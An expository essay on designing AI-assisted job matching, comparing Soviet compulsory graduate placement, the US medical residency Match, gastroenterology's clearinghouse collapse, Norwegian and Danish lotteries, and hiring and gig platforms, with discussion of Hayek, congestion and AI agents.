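# Designing AI job matching: lessons from Soviet graduate placement, medical residency matching and hiring platforms

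## How commissions, clearinghouses and platforms assign work

Job matching determines which worker takes which job. In an ordinary labour market, workers and employers search for each other on their own and settle for the best option they have found. Governments, professions and companies have often replaced part of that search with an organised procedure. In *planned assignment*, a state places people in jobs under an official plan and requires them to take up the post, as the Soviet Union did with its graduates from 1933 to 1990. A *clearinghouse* is a central body that collects ranked lists from workers and employers and uses them to compute who goes where. American medicine has used one, called the Match, to fill doctors' first training posts since 1952. A *platform* is a private or public online service that ranks candidates, recommends jobs or dispatches tasks.

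An AI system can advise a commission, supply a clearinghouse with information or order the search results on a website. Its effect on the people involved depends considerably on which of these it does, so it is useful to understand in some detail how the older systems worked, including their administrative procedures.

### Soviet graduate placement

The Soviet system grew out of a shortage of trained people. On 15 September 1933 the government decreed that graduates of higher institutes and technical colleges (*tekhnikums*) owed the state five years of work, since it had paid for their education. Skachkova's legal history of the system, *Молодые специалисты* ("Young specialists", 2014), describes the terms. The commissariat, or ministry, that ran the school chose each graduate's workplace. Employers could not use graduates outside the field they had trained in, and graduates who found their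 own jobs or failed to report to their assigned ones broke the law. Five days after the decree, New Zealand's Otago Daily Times reported in *Experts in Russia* (1933) that at least 500,000 students had to serve wherever the state sent them or be considered "criminal obstructors".

From 1940, Soviet courts could sentence a graduate who dodged an assignment to two to four months in jail, and one who arrived late without good reason to up to six months of corrective labour on reduced pay. In 1948 the government cut the term of service from five years to three but kept the criminal penalties, and graduates who had served a sentence still had to work their three years afterwards. Skachkova records that criminal liability for leaving a job without permission ended in 1956.

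*The National Politics of Labor Policy* (Grossman, 1977) describes the form the procedure had taken by the late 1960s. Grossman worked for the CIA and relied largely on Soviet decrees and statistics, so the account is stronger on the rules than on what happened in practice. Under a decree of March 1968, each republic drew up a distribution plan for its graduates, which central planners in Moscow coordinated and approved. Each college then had its own plan, listing the enterprises that were to receive its graduates in each speciality. These plans set the number of graduates but did not yet assign individual students to jobs.

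At each college, a Commission for the Personal Distribution of Young Specialists assigned graduates to jobs. The college director chaired it, and a representative of the ministry or industry that the college mainly served was deputy chair. The Communist Party and the Komsomol (the party's youth league) also sent members, and the commission could admit deans and people from local enterprises. Graduates had no representative of their own, except arguably the Komsomol's.

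Titor (2025), a Russian legal scholar who wants to bring placement back for doctors, writes in *Государственное распределение выпускников медицинских вузов* ("State placement of medical graduates") that the commission considered a student's speciality, marks, research, health, family situation and home address. Titor adds that students with the best marks chose first, and regards this as a guard against corruption. Economists call such a rule *serial dictatorship*. Workers take turns choosing from the remaining jobs, in an order set by lottery or merit. It is hard to say how strictly commissions followed this rule. Grossman writes that, before 1957, a graduate "with little promise or pull" had to accept a low-priority industry in a place with few amenities, but pull should not have mattered if students chose in order of their marks.

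The college had to finish all this at least four months before graduation. The graduate then had to work in the post for three years. This was the *binding period*, the time an assigned worker must stay or pay a penalty. Gateway to Russia's *How Soviet people got a job*, a popular history, notes that employers had to house the graduates, whose travel and moving costs were also covered.

The rules bound managers as well as graduates. A manager could not hire anyone less than three years out of college without papers showing either an assignment to that enterprise or permission to look for work independently. Nor could a manager dismiss an assigned specialist without the ministry's permission. This protected graduates but made bad assignments hard to correct, since the rules barred even a transfer within the same plant. In July 1972 the government added a one-year probationary period. Grossman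 thinks the apparent aim was to limit a bad assignment to a year.

Under the rules, the commission could let graduates find their own work only if they were disabled, pregnant, or married to either a member of the armed forces covered by the decree or another specialist still serving an assignment. Even then, it was supposed to do so only when the plan had no suitable post. About 15 percent of the graduates subject to placement in 1975 received this permission. That seems high for such narrow exceptions, and suggests that either commissions interpreted the rules generously or the plan did not have a suitable job for everyone.

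Leaving an assignment later was harder but possible. Armstrong (1982), in *Control of Mobility of Labor in the Soviet Union*, lists the accepted grounds: illness or disability, a breach of labour law by the manager, or some other "respectable reason", such as the serious illness of an only surviving parent in a distant city, or marriage to someone from another region. Armstrong had heard that young specialists often looked for a spouse in a warm part of the country. The ministry had to agree to the release, normally on the manager's recommendation. If the manager refused to recommend it, the factory's trade union committee could do so instead.

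Graduates who ignored the assignment and took another job were dismissed when the ministry found out. The manager then wrote the reason in their labour book, the employment record that every later employer would ask to see. Open refusal seems to have been rare. Gateway to Russia reports 130 refusals among more than 7,000 Leningrad graduates in 1959. But refusing did not lift the duty to go, so we can infer little from the low number about how many graduates were content with their posts.

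The Council of Ministers abolished compulsory placement in December 1990. Belarus still assigns graduates to jobs, and Russia now uses training contracts that carry a duty to work.

### How much of the labour market the plan covered

Grossman's figures show that compulsory placement covered only a small part of the Soviet workforce. In 1975 it applied to about 1.2 million people who had finished full-time courses at higher institutes and technical colleges. They made up 63 percent of that year's graduating class, down from 83 percent in 1955. The rest had studied in the evening or by correspondence, usually while working, and could turn down any job the authorities offered.

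Other young people faced a looser system. The 1.7 million who left full-time vocational schools in 1975 had no compulsory assignment under the rules then in force, although most of their schools belonged to a ministry or enterprise that expected to employ them. For pupils leaving general secondary school, local commissions circulated lists of vacancies. When two year-groups graduated at once in 1966, the government ordered enterprises to hire school leavers in numbers equal to between 0.5 and 10 percent of their payroll. Across all these full-time schools, roughly one leaver in five was subject to compulsory placement.

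Adults mostly found their own work. Armstrong explains that an ordinary worker on an open-ended contract could quit on two weeks' notice without giving a reason. The state steered these workers with wages, paying more in heavy industry and in remote or uncomfortable places. In 1969 it also reopened labour exchanges, which had been closed for 39 years, and by 1975 they operated in 278 cities. Yet in 1974 about 86 percent of new industrial hires in the Russian republic got their jobs without organised help, the same share as in 1968. That figure comes from a Soviet labour journal and covers only one republic and one sector, but none of Grossman's other figures contradict it.

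The Soviet state assigned specialists their first jobs, while most other workers chose their own. At any one time perhaps three million people were serving out an assignment, a little over 2 percent of a labour force of 135 million. The state also limited everyone else's choices. It controlled where people could live through internal passports and police registration, and Skachkova recounts that from 1961 to 1991 it punished able-bodied adults who avoided socially useful work.

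### One year of the Match

A new doctor in the United States needs a residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, because every state requires at least a year of it before granting a full licence. Hospitals also need a regular supply of residents, and before the Match they competed for them by making offers early, sometimes to students in only their third year of medical school. Students took the first offer because they could not know whether another would follow. Economists call it *unravelling* when employers make offers ever earlier to hire before their rivals. This account comes from the *Statement for the Record* (2025) of the Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals. The association was defending the Match before a congressional hearing on the Match's antitrust exemption, but its account of this history follows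 the economist Alvin Roth's.

The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), a private non-profit body, runs the Match once a year. The cycle that ended in March 2026 began the previous May, when hospitals started to register their training programmes. Applications opened on 3 September and interviews ran until about February, according to The DO's *The NRMP 2026 Match and ERAS timeline for residency applicants* (2025). The NRMP does not handle applications or interviews. Applications go through separate services, the best known of which belongs to the AAMC, and each programme decides whom to interview. Under the NRMP's *Match Participation Agreement for Applicants* (2025), applicants can expect programmes to offer no more interviews than they have slots for and to allow at least 48 hours for a reply.

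Each applicant then submits a *preference list*, a ranking of the options they would accept, and each programme ranks applicants in the same way. According to the NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match Calendar* (2025), the ranking system opened on 2 February and closed at 9 p.m. on 4 March. Programmes may not ask applicants how they intend to rank. Two people who want to live in the same place can register as a couple and rank pairs of programmes; 1,258 couples did so in 2026, and both partners matched in 1,113 of them. The NRMP's computer then processes the lists using a form of *deferred acceptance*, a procedure in which programmes hold applications provisionally until no applicant wants to make another application.

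On Monday 16 March 2026 applicants learned whether they had matched, and at noon on Friday 20 March they learned where. (In the current cycle they will learn where on 19 March 2027, according to NRMP's *2027 Main Residency Match Calendar* (2026).) Applicants cannot withdraw after the ranking deadline, and the result is binding, so neither the new doctor nor the hospital can release the other. Only the NRMP can grant a waiver, for serious and extreme hardship, a change of specialty or ineligibility to start, and the applicant may not apply for another post until it does. No court or arbitrator can review its decision. The binding period is short, however. Under NRMP's agreement, a resident who stays through the first 45 days of training has honoured the commitment, whereas a Soviet graduate owed three years.

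NRMP (2026) reported that 53,373 people registered for the match, 48,050 of them submitted a list, and hospitals offered 44,344 posts. The algorithm filled 41,482 of the posts, or 93.5 percent. Of the applicants who submitted lists, 38,354, or just under 80 percent, matched to a first-year post. The rate was 93.5 percent among final-year students at American schools granting the MD degree, 70.0 percent among US citizens who had trained abroad, and 56.4 percent among foreign citizens who had trained abroad. Much of the shortfall came from a lack of posts. Hospitals offered 41,126 first-year posts, so nearly 7,000 of the people who submitted lists would have gone without one under any rule.

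Unmatched applicants have a second round in the same week, the Supplemental Offer and Acceptance Program. NRMP's *2026 Match Week & SOAP Schedule* (2025) sets out the timetable. On Monday morning, unmatched applicants see which programmes still have vacancies and start applying, but they may not contact a programme until it contacts them. Programmes read applications and hold interviews from Tuesday. On Thursday, offers go out at nine, noon, three and six o'clock, and applicants have two hours to accept or reject each one.

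Programmes submit preference lists for this round, but applicants do not. An applicant with an offer therefore has to guess whether a better one will come later that day, which is the kind of guess the main Match is designed to prevent. The round does fill most of its posts. Of the 2,851 that entered it, 219 were still vacant when it closed, according to NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). After both rounds, 84.7 percent of applicants who had submitted lists for the main Match had a place, and about 7,350 did not.

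### Hiring platforms and gig platforms

On a hiring platform such as LinkedIn or Indeed, employers post vacancies and workers post profiles. Software suggests jobs to workers and candidates to recruiters, and ranks what each side sees. Neither side is committed until both sign a contract, and in that sense a platform leaves people freer than a commission or a clearinghouse does. But the ranking still influences who gets hired, because recruiters are unlikely to see a candidate on the tenth page of results.

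These services also make applying very easy, which can cause *congestion*, meaning more applications or offers than the market can process in the time available. A clearinghouse relieves some of this congestion by using a computer to process thousands of offers and refusals that would otherwise be made by telephone and letter. It does not reduce the number of applications that programmes must read before they can rank anyone.

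Gig platforms such as Uber and DoorDash offer work one task at a time. When a customer requests a ride, the software picks a nearby driver, who has a few seconds to accept before the offer goes to someone else. The company typically sets the price or the formula behind it, collects ratings, and can close the account of a worker whose record falls short. Of the platforms, these come closest to assigning work. Each task is small and the worker can decline it, but the software makes a great many offers a day, and frequent refusals may affect what it offers next.

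### What AI adds

The first addition is a prediction about each possible pair of applicant and job. The 2026 Match had 48,050 applicants and 6,809 programme tracks, which make about 327 million possible pairs, and people looked at a tiny fraction of them. A statistical model trained on records of earlier workers and jobs can estimate, for every pair, how likely the applicant is to accept the job, to do it well and to still be there in two years.

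The model estimates what a person will do, largely from what other people did, whereas a preference list records what the person wants, or at least what the person chose to report. A designer has to decide whether the estimates should help people find options to rank or replace the ranking. Replacing it moves a platform somewhat closer to planned assignment. Designers also need access to records, and the NRMP forbids anyone to use the data it provides in machine-learning or AI tools without its written consent.

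Language models also make it easy to process free text. A Soviet commission worked from marks, speciality, health and family status, presumably in part because a committee can handle only so many facts about each graduate. A model can read CVs, references and job advertisements in bulk and pick out skills or constraints that the forms didn't cover. It can write these documents just as easily, so employers can now learn less about an applicant from a polished cover letter.

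Workers and employers can also use agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their behalf. A worker's agent can search for vacancies, fill in forms, answer screening questions and book interviews. An employer's agent can sift the applications and conduct a first interview. Once both sides have agents, workers' free time no longer limits how many applications they send, and congestion could get much worse. It could also ease if agents compare detailed requirements before anyone applies. How useful an agent is to the worker or employer it acts for will depend on whose instructions it actually follows, which is not obvious when the platform supplies the agent.

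### Exit, voice and four tests

The economist Albert Hirschman provided terms for comparing these systems from the worker's side. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how a firm, an association or a state finds out that it is getting worse. Its customers or members can leave, which is exit, or stay and complain, which is voice. Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways kept performing badly despite competition from lorries, and Hirschman thought this was because the customers who cared most, and would have complained most, had already switched to lorries.

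*Exit* is the ability to refuse an assignment or leave it without severe hardship, and *voice* is the ability to object, appeal, and influence the assignment rules. Soviet specialists had little exit except through marriage or illness, but they could voice objections through the trade union committee. Applicants in the Match can leave freely until the ranking deadline and again after the 45th day of training. They have some voice over the rules because three medical students and three residents sit on the NRMP's board of 20, but an applicant whom the NRMP refuses a waiver cannot appeal further. Gig workers can log off at any moment, but this exit is worth less if they need the work to pay rent. They may also have nowhere to complain except the company's own support channel.

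Exit and voice bear on four things that one can ask of any matching system, old or new.

*Match quality* is whether people end up in jobs that suit them and do the work well. Economists often use a narrower standard, the *stable match*, an assignment in which no worker and employer would both rather have each other than what they got. Suppose a hospital takes Ben although it ranked Ana higher, and Ana is placed somewhere she likes less than that hospital. Ana then has *justified envy*, meaning that she wants a job held by someone the employer ranked below her. She and the hospital also have a reason to strike a private deal, and if enough pairs do this, the clearinghouse will lose its participants. However, stability doesn't measure whether workers and employers judged well when they ranked each other.

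*Freedom* covers the range of jobs a worker can choose from, the consequences of refusing a job and how long the worker must stay in one. It also covers pay, because employers can pay less when workers have few alternatives, an ability called *monopsony power*.

*Truthful reporting* matters because all of these systems assign work using what people tell them. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by reporting false preferences. When a rule isn't strategy-proof, well-advised people misreport their preferences, and the system matches them using false information. Soviet placement had a similar problem, since a marriage of convenience could change where the commission sent someone.

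*Acceptance* is whether the people concerned, including employers, go along with the result and regard it as legitimate. Often it shows in whether they turn up. In 1963 the Soviet leadership named bad housing and living conditions as the main reason graduates failed to arrive at their posts, and told employers to improve them. It also began to withhold diplomas until graduates had worked for a year. Skachkova writes that this measure was ineffective, and within a few years colleges were again handing out diplomas at graduation.

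## Deciding whether a central system is needed

A government, profession or company that is unhappy with how people find jobs has four options. It can leave workers and employers to search for each other, recommend jobs and candidates without binding anyone, run a clearinghouse that both sides are free to join, or assign people to posts and require them to go.

Assignment can still leave workers some choice. Until 2013, new doctors in Norway drew lots for the order in which they chose among hospitals with places left, and the hospitals had no say in whom they got. *Pure-Chance Jobs versus a Labor Market* (Arora, Goff and Hjort, 2021) reports that at least 30 countries fill first jobs in some public-service occupations through a central mechanism.

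Workers and employers give up more of the decision as a system moves from open search towards assignment. So it makes sense to start with open search, find out what is going wrong, and pick the option that would fix it while leaving them the most say.

### How open search breaks down

Niederle and Roth (2007) explain in *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement, Wages, and Hiring* that much of the trouble comes from the time it takes to make and consider an offer. Suppose a hospital has one post and offers it to its favourite candidate, who declines after two weeks. By then the hospital's second choice may have accepted a job elsewhere. This congestion in offers can happen even with a modest number of applicants.

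Employers protect themselves in ways that make the market worse. They may make what economists call *exploding offers*, which candidates must answer within days or even on the spot. Rival employers then have to make their own offers sooner, and the market unravels. Employers may also pass over the candidates they like best, because a refusal would leave them less time to reach the next person on the list.

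Economists call a market *thick* when many workers and employers are available at once and can compare their options. Exploding offers can make even a large market thin, because each candidate deals with only one or two employers at a time. Early hiring also relies on poorer information. A hospital that picks a doctor two years before the job starts has seen less of that doctor's work, and the doctor may not yet know which specialty suits them.

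American federal judges, who hire new law graduates as clerks, repeatedly tried to prevent early offers by setting a date before which nobody could make one. These reforms lasted three years on average, and all had failed except the one in force when Niederle and Roth wrote. Even under that one, most offers expired quickly and many applicants received only one offer.

Changing the rules on acceptances works better. Most American graduate schools have agreed that a student who accepts a place before 15 April can still withdraw until that date. A department therefore gains little by pressing a student for an early answer, because the student can leave for a better offer. Niederle and Roth found in laboratory markets that either banning exploding offers, which expire quickly, or making early acceptances non-binding helped to prevent early hiring. However, they designed these small markets to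 avoid congestion, so the experiment does not show whether such a rule is enough when employers have long lists of candidates to work through.

A clearinghouse deals at once with unravelling, exploding offers and congestion in offers. A computer makes all the offers and refusals in one run, and no employer drops out until the run ends, so an applicant loses nothing by trying for an unlikely first choice.

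It does little about congestion in *applications*. Recommendation software is better suited to that problem, provided it steers people towards jobs they have some chance of getting. If it shows everyone the same attractive vacancies, it will make the congestion worse. Assignment would end all of these problems by ending the search itself, but they don't justify nearly that much compulsion. The case for assignment is stronger for posts that people know about and would refuse.

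### A clearinghouse that collapsed and came back

American gastroenterology provides unusually good evidence about what a clearinghouse changes. Doctors enter the field through a fellowship, a training post after residency. The profession filled these posts through a clearinghouse from 1986 until the late 1990s and again from 2006, so Niederle and Roth could compare the same market with and without one.

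Before 1986, hospitals made offers years in advance, despite guidelines on dates. The clearinghouse moved hiring to one year before the job began, and for a decade it generally filled about 90 percent or more of its posts. Then the profession concluded that the country was training too many gastroenterologists. It planned to cut the number of fellows by a quarter to a half over five years, and from 1996 it required three years of training instead of two.

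The number of applicants fell even faster than the number of posts, from 433 applicants for 337 posts in 1995 to 277 for 298 in 1996. The clearinghouse filled only 75 percent of posts in 1996, and hospitals began hiring before it ran. They withdrew about 5 percent of advertised posts that year, 44 percent in 1998 and 60 percent in 1999, when 14 posts were left.

A shortage of applicants cannot be the whole explanation, because the infectious disease clearinghouse operated through the same years with fewer applicants than posts. Niederle and Roth think the surprise mattered. Hospitals could see that applications had fallen sharply, but applicants did not know how scarce they were and may have been afraid to turn down an early offer. In a laboratory experiment by Niederle, Roth and a colleague, workers who knew they were scarce were more likely to refuse early offers and wait. If this explanation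 is right, organizers could protect a clearinghouse quite cheaply by telling everyone each year how many applicants and posts there are.

In January 2005 Niederle, Roth and the gastroenterologist Deborah Proctor surveyed the 154 eligible fellowship programmes about hiring without a clearinghouse. Sixty-four replied, with large and prestigious programmes somewhat overrepresented. Among the 44 that gave dates for their offers, fewer than 60 percent had one open on any given day. A fifth of programmes said that every candidate had replied within an hour. A third considered how likely a candidate was to accept before deciding whether to make an offer. Programmes were still moving their interviews earlier each year, long after the clearinghouse had collapsed.

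The collapse also made fellows less likely to change hospitals after residency. Using the career records of 9,180 fellows, Niederle and Roth found that the share who moved to a new hospital was about 8 percentage points higher in the clearinghouse years than before. After the collapse, it fell nearly 10 points below its level in the clearinghouse's last six years. Moves between cities fell less, and moves between states did not change reliably. The data after the collapse cover only three graduating years. Niederle and Roth found no sign that gastroenterology had attracted doctors who were more likely to move anyway while the clearinghouse was running. They also found no effect on pay.

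More movement doesn't prove that the matches were better, because a hospital knows its own residents well and some of those who stayed may have been well matched. But a doctor with an hour to decide had little chance to compare hospitals, and the hospitals couldn't compare many doctors either.

In 2005, 50 of the 60 programme directors who answered the question said they would prefer a clearinghouse if most programmes stuck to it. Their main worry was that rivals would cheat by hiring early. The professional societies therefore adopted a version of the graduate-school rule, letting applicants who had accepted an early offer give it up and enter the clearinghouse. This made it safe for programmes to wait to hire. In June 2006, 121 of the 154 programmes took part and filled 98 percent of the posts they offered.

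Some less prestigious programmes did not want the clearinghouse back, because they had been able to keep talented local residents while the market was fragmented. A designer who asks employers whether they want a clearinghouse should expect this objection and find out which employers are making it.

### How much a central system can know

A clearinghouse calculates matches centrally, but workers and employers decide for themselves how to rank each other. A recommender has to make some of its own estimates of who suits which job, and an authority that assigns people without asking for their rankings has to make all of those judgements itself.

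The classic argument that no central authority can know enough comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who attacked economic planning in general in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among millions of people, each of whom knows things about "the particular circumstances of time and place" that nobody else does. One of his examples is knowing of a skill someone has that could be better used.

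Such knowledge is hard to send to a central office. Officials compiling statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may determine whether a decision is good. Circumstances also change daily. Hayek proposed leaving decisions to the people on the spot, who can learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its users need only see that the price has gone up.

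The argument applies to jobs. A ward manager may know that a post needs somebody who can work with one difficult surgeon, and an applicant may know that she will quit if she can't get home at weekends to see her father. Neither fact is likely to appear on a form, and people may not be able to put such things into words until someone asks. A Soviet placement commission had graduates' marks, specialities and family details, but it would have missed many such facts.

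Hayek's argument is much weaker against a clearinghouse, because the people with local knowledge supply the rankings. His alternative, the price system, also has limits for jobs like these. He conceded that prices work less well as they become more rigid, and 59 of 63 gastroenterology programmes in the 2005 survey paid all their fellows the same salary. Pay that does not vary with the person can do little to sort people into posts.

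Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local know-how into data that a central office can copy, and it lets that office process far more information. They model a firm, such as a café chain, with a headquarters and two local managers who put effort into things like learning what the neighbourhood wants to eat. Let λ be the factor by which this effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs all the cafés together. Let α be the share of the return on their effort that managers could still get without headquarters. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if

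λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could get half the return on their own, for instance, coordination would need to make their effort more than 2.5 times as productive. All this assumes that headquarters can obtain what the managers know. When it can't, local ownership does better in the model, as Hayek would have expected.

Limited attention raises the bar further. If headquarters can handle only K out of N cafés, the condition becomes

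λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

If a central system can handle ten times as many cafés, the required gain therefore falls to a tenth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make this possible. Their early evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell shops when to bake and when to call in extra staff, and Walmart's head office decides what each store stocks.

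Careers differ from the cookie example because headquarters in the model gains by owning the assets that managers used to own, but no employer or platform can own a worker. Even if it copies a record of what the worker knows, the worker still decides whether to turn up and how hard to work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation could discourage people from investing in their skills. Job matching also involves many rare cases and unusual preferences, which they accept AI handles less well, although they expect this weakness to shrink. Law and public opinion may also keep people in charge of decisions that AI could make well.

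AI could also spread knowledge outwards. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that AI could pass headquarters' know-how, in marketing and supply chains for example, to local owners, who would then need headquarters less. In hiring, the equivalent would be an applicant whose AI adviser knows as much about pay, turnover and working conditions as the employer's recruiter does. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about command economies.

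Some information also emerges only when people meet, so no system could extract it from earlier records. Niederle and Roth report an early impression that interviews became more informative after the gastroenterology clearinghouse returned. One reason was that an interview no longer led straight to an offer, so candidates were more relaxed and less anxious to please.

AI therefore weakens Hayek's argument most for facts that can be recorded, such as the shifts a job involves or the skills it actually uses, and least for what a particular person wants. This supports using AI to help people find and compare options much more than it supports letting AI choose for them.

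### What happened when China and Norway stopped assigning graduates

China's government came to accept a version of Hayek's view in the 1980s. The older system, which Zhao describes in *Government Brain Drain*, followed a yearly central plan, much as Soviet placement did. People called it an "arranged marriage" because graduates and employers did not meet beforehand. Graduates who refused their post had to repay their tuition and could not work in the public sector for some years. In 1987 the government introduced a "two-way search", in which employers met graduates directly, because it reasoned that the market had more detailed information about skills and jobs. In 1994 it stopped guaranteeing graduates a job.

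Zhao estimated the effect of the 1994 reform using a 2005 population survey, comparing people who finished their studies before and after it, and comparing graduates with less educated people of the same ages. Graduates' earnings fell by 4 to 5 percent. They became 2.1 percentage points less likely to work in the public sector and 1.1 points more likely to be entrepreneurs. After the reform, places with more graduates in subjects related to an industry gained more private firms in that industry, but not more state firms. Design patents and trademarks also increased.

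It is hard to judge assignment from these results because China was also privatising state firms at the time, and in 1994 it reformed its taxes and devalued its currency. Zhao found no sign that the effect on earnings was larger in places more exposed to the tax and currency reforms, which makes them a less likely explanation but does not rule them out. The 1994 placement reform also ended both assignment and the guarantee of a state job for graduates who could not find their own work, as many already did by then. Zhao attributes the lower earnings to the loss of this guarantee, which left more graduates competing for other jobs. A government that ends assignment may therefore need another way to protect graduates who cannot find work.

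Norway's change was more clear-cut. From 1954 to 2013, a lottery set the order in which new doctors chose their 18-month residencies. After that, doctors applied directly to hospitals, which selected whom to hire. Arora and colleagues studied 9,049 doctors who started under the lottery between 1992 and 2012, and 2,903 who started in the open market between 2013 and 2017.

Chance determined which hospitals were left when a doctor's turn came, so the researchers could separate the effect of a hospital from the kind of doctor who chooses it. They sorted hospitals into four groups by popularity. A first job in the most popular group raised annual earnings five years after graduation by about $28,000 compared with a first job in the remotest regions. A first job in the third most popular group raised them by about $38,000, so doctors were evidently choosing hospitals for reasons besides money.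 The researchers estimated the value of those other attractions from how early in the lottery order doctors picked each group.

They then applied these estimates to the hospitals where doctors went after 2013. Predicted earnings fell by about $200 a year for women and $600 for men, but doctors liked these hospitals better, which was worth about $1,900 to women and $3,900 to men. The net gain was about 5 percent of what doctors had got from their first jobs under the lottery, and men gained nearly twice as much as women.

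This gain is modest, and it may overstate the benefit of the market. The share of doctors starting in the most popular hospitals rose from about 34 to 38 percent, so part of the improvement probably came from where the posts were. The calculation uses averages for men and women, so it misses individual tastes. It also leaves out hospitals and patients, although one purpose of the lottery was fair access to health care. The main limitation is that Norway replaced a lottery that ignored hospitals' preferences. A clearinghouse that used both sides' lists might have done better than either system, but the Norwegian data do not show whether it would have.

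When Denmark still used a lottery for medical internships, doctors with the best numbers could go almost anywhere they liked, while those who chose last often ended up in rural areas far from a teaching hospital. *Causal Effects of Early Career Sorting on Labor and Marriage Market Choices*, by Fadlon, Lyngse and Nielsen, compares the two groups for up to ten years after graduation. An internship lasts only a year to eighteen months, and men with bad numbers recovered. But women with bad numbers were 25 percent less likely to take a medical doctorate (about 16 percent did, instead of 21 percent). Those who were single at graduation went on to have 11.5 percent more children than single women with the best numbers.

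The researchers project that the lottery's effects account for 10 to 14 percent of the pay gap between male and female doctors three decades later, although men and women initially wanted much the same posts. Men with bad lottery numbers seem to have searched and moved more afterwards, and women with bad numbers rated their mentoring lower. The study gives no reason to prefer a market to a lottery, because somebody has to take the rural internships under any system. It does mean that a short binding period can have long consequences, and that equal chances in the draw are not enough to keep careers equal. A designer could respond by following people after placement and offering those who drew badly good mentors and help with moving.

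### More applications, and a possible use for AI agents

Open search has become much more congested in the past few years. Recruiters now process about 291 applications for each hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to data from the recruiting firm Ashby reported by Axios (2026) in August. The chief executive of the hiring platform Greenhouse told Fortune (2026) in July that the average advertisement there attracts about 254 applicants. Users of the job-search service Simplify sent an average of 45 applications in May 2025, up from 22 a month the year before, according to Fortune (2025).

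The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) describes a recruiter in Utah who advertised a remote job on LinkedIn and had 400 applications within 12 hours. She took the advertisement down a few days later, when she had more than 1,200, and was still sorting through them after three months.

AI is surely one cause, since job seekers can now buy a tool for about $20 that applies on their behalf, but how much of the rise it explains is less clear. Equitable Growth's *How job-matching technologies can build a fairer and more efficient U.S. labor* (2018) already described how online job boards multiplied applications. Ashby measures the rise from nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. The software company SAP, whose data show applicants per early-career opening doubling since 2021, thinks the wider economy probably caused part of the increase. Most of these numbers also come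 from companies that sell hiring software.

The damage may be easy to miss in the usual statistics. Darling (2026) argues in *The Tinder-ization of the job market* that AI's effect on the labour market shows up in the hiring rate, while layoffs and employment have looked fairly normal. Employers use AI to filter the large number of applications, but Axios reports that only 21 percent of recruiters were very confident that their systems were not rejecting qualified people. It also reports that 38 percent of applicants had given up on a job because it involved an AI interview.

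Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues explain in *The Coasean Singularity* why mass applications are hard to stop. Each applicant gains a little from sending one more application, but the employer has to read it. The researchers expect platforms to respond by charging for applications or limiting their number. A limit seems fairer to job seekers than a charge, which would be hardest on people without work.

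They also suggest that AI agents could make central matching easy. Deferred acceptance needs each participant to rank the options, and nobody will rank thousands of freelancers or vacancies by hand. An agent could talk to a worker about what they want, find patterns in what they choose and produce the whole ranking. Employers' agents would do the same, and a computer could find a stable match from the lists. Most platforms today instead show everyone much the same "best" options, which leaves many people unmatched.

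This would remove an obstacle, but the argument for it is still mostly theoretical. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot fully describe their preferences and that agents may misread them. Small errors matter more when someone cares about many things, as people choosing a job usually do.

Medical clearinghouses also rely on more than rankings. Their jobs all start at about the same time, whereas most other vacancies open and close throughout the year. Their participants have usually met before they rank each other. If an agent's list committed a worker to an employer they had never spoken to, the worker would be closer to a Soviet graduate than to a doctor in the Match. It would be safer to use the agents' rankings to decide who interviews whom, and to let the workers and employers make the final choice. Each employer would also have fewer applications to read.

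### Signs of which option a market needs

The first things to check are when employers make offers and how long candidates have to answer. If employers make offers earlier each year, demand quick answers and rarely compete for a candidate at the same time, the market has a timing problem. The lightest remedy is to make early acceptances non-binding. If employers still cannot work through their lists before good candidates take other jobs, a clearinghouse is worth setting up.

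Some markets are more prone to unravelling than others. Niederle and Roth suggest that the risk is greatest where offers take a long time or cost a lot to make, and where employers have a fixed number of posts. A hospital with one fellowship, for example, cannot take a second good candidate who turns up late. The size of the market matters less, since unravelling has occurred in both gastroenterology, with about 300 fellows a year, and the far larger medical residency market. Competitive pay does not prevent it either. In the late 1980s, large American law firms competed on salaries every year and still hired earlier and earlier.

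A clearinghouse also needs jobs that start at the same time and a body that most employers trust, such as a professional association. Most employers should agree to take part before it opens, and it should have a rule that lets workers out of early commitments. If an unexpected shortage of workers or employers is coming, as in gastroenterology in 1996, it would be wise to publish the numbers of workers and jobs well before anyone has to decide.

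If applications are rising but hiring dates are steady, the market probably has a different problem. An employer that receives 1,000 applications and reads 50 needs fewer and better-directed ones, so the options to try are recommendation and limits on applying. Recommendation also suits a market where workers don't know which jobs exist. Open search is probably working well enough to leave alone where jobs open all year, employers can make room for a good extra candidate, and people have time to compare offers.

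When posts stay vacant after workers have seen them and had a fair chance to apply, that is a sign they are unattractive. Better software will not fill them. The options are to improve the pay and conditions, accept that some posts will stay empty, or assign people who would rather be elsewhere.

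## Finding out what jobs exist and what they require

A clearinghouse, a recommender and an assigning authority all need a list of vacancies and some idea of what each job involves. They get most of this information from employers, who may not know what they need and sometimes gain by misreporting it. Workers misreport too. A well-chosen matching rule can remove much of their reason to, but it can't make employers describe jobs accurately or stop them from advertising jobs that don't exist.

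### Why Soviet enterprises asked for too many specialists

According to Skachkova, under a decree of August 1954 each Soviet ministry sent the Ministry of Higher Education a list of the specialists it needed, and the Ministry of Higher Education divided the job placements among the country's colleges. Training an engineer took about five years, so a request could affect the number trained only if it came years before they started work. In that time, a factory might change its products or machinery.

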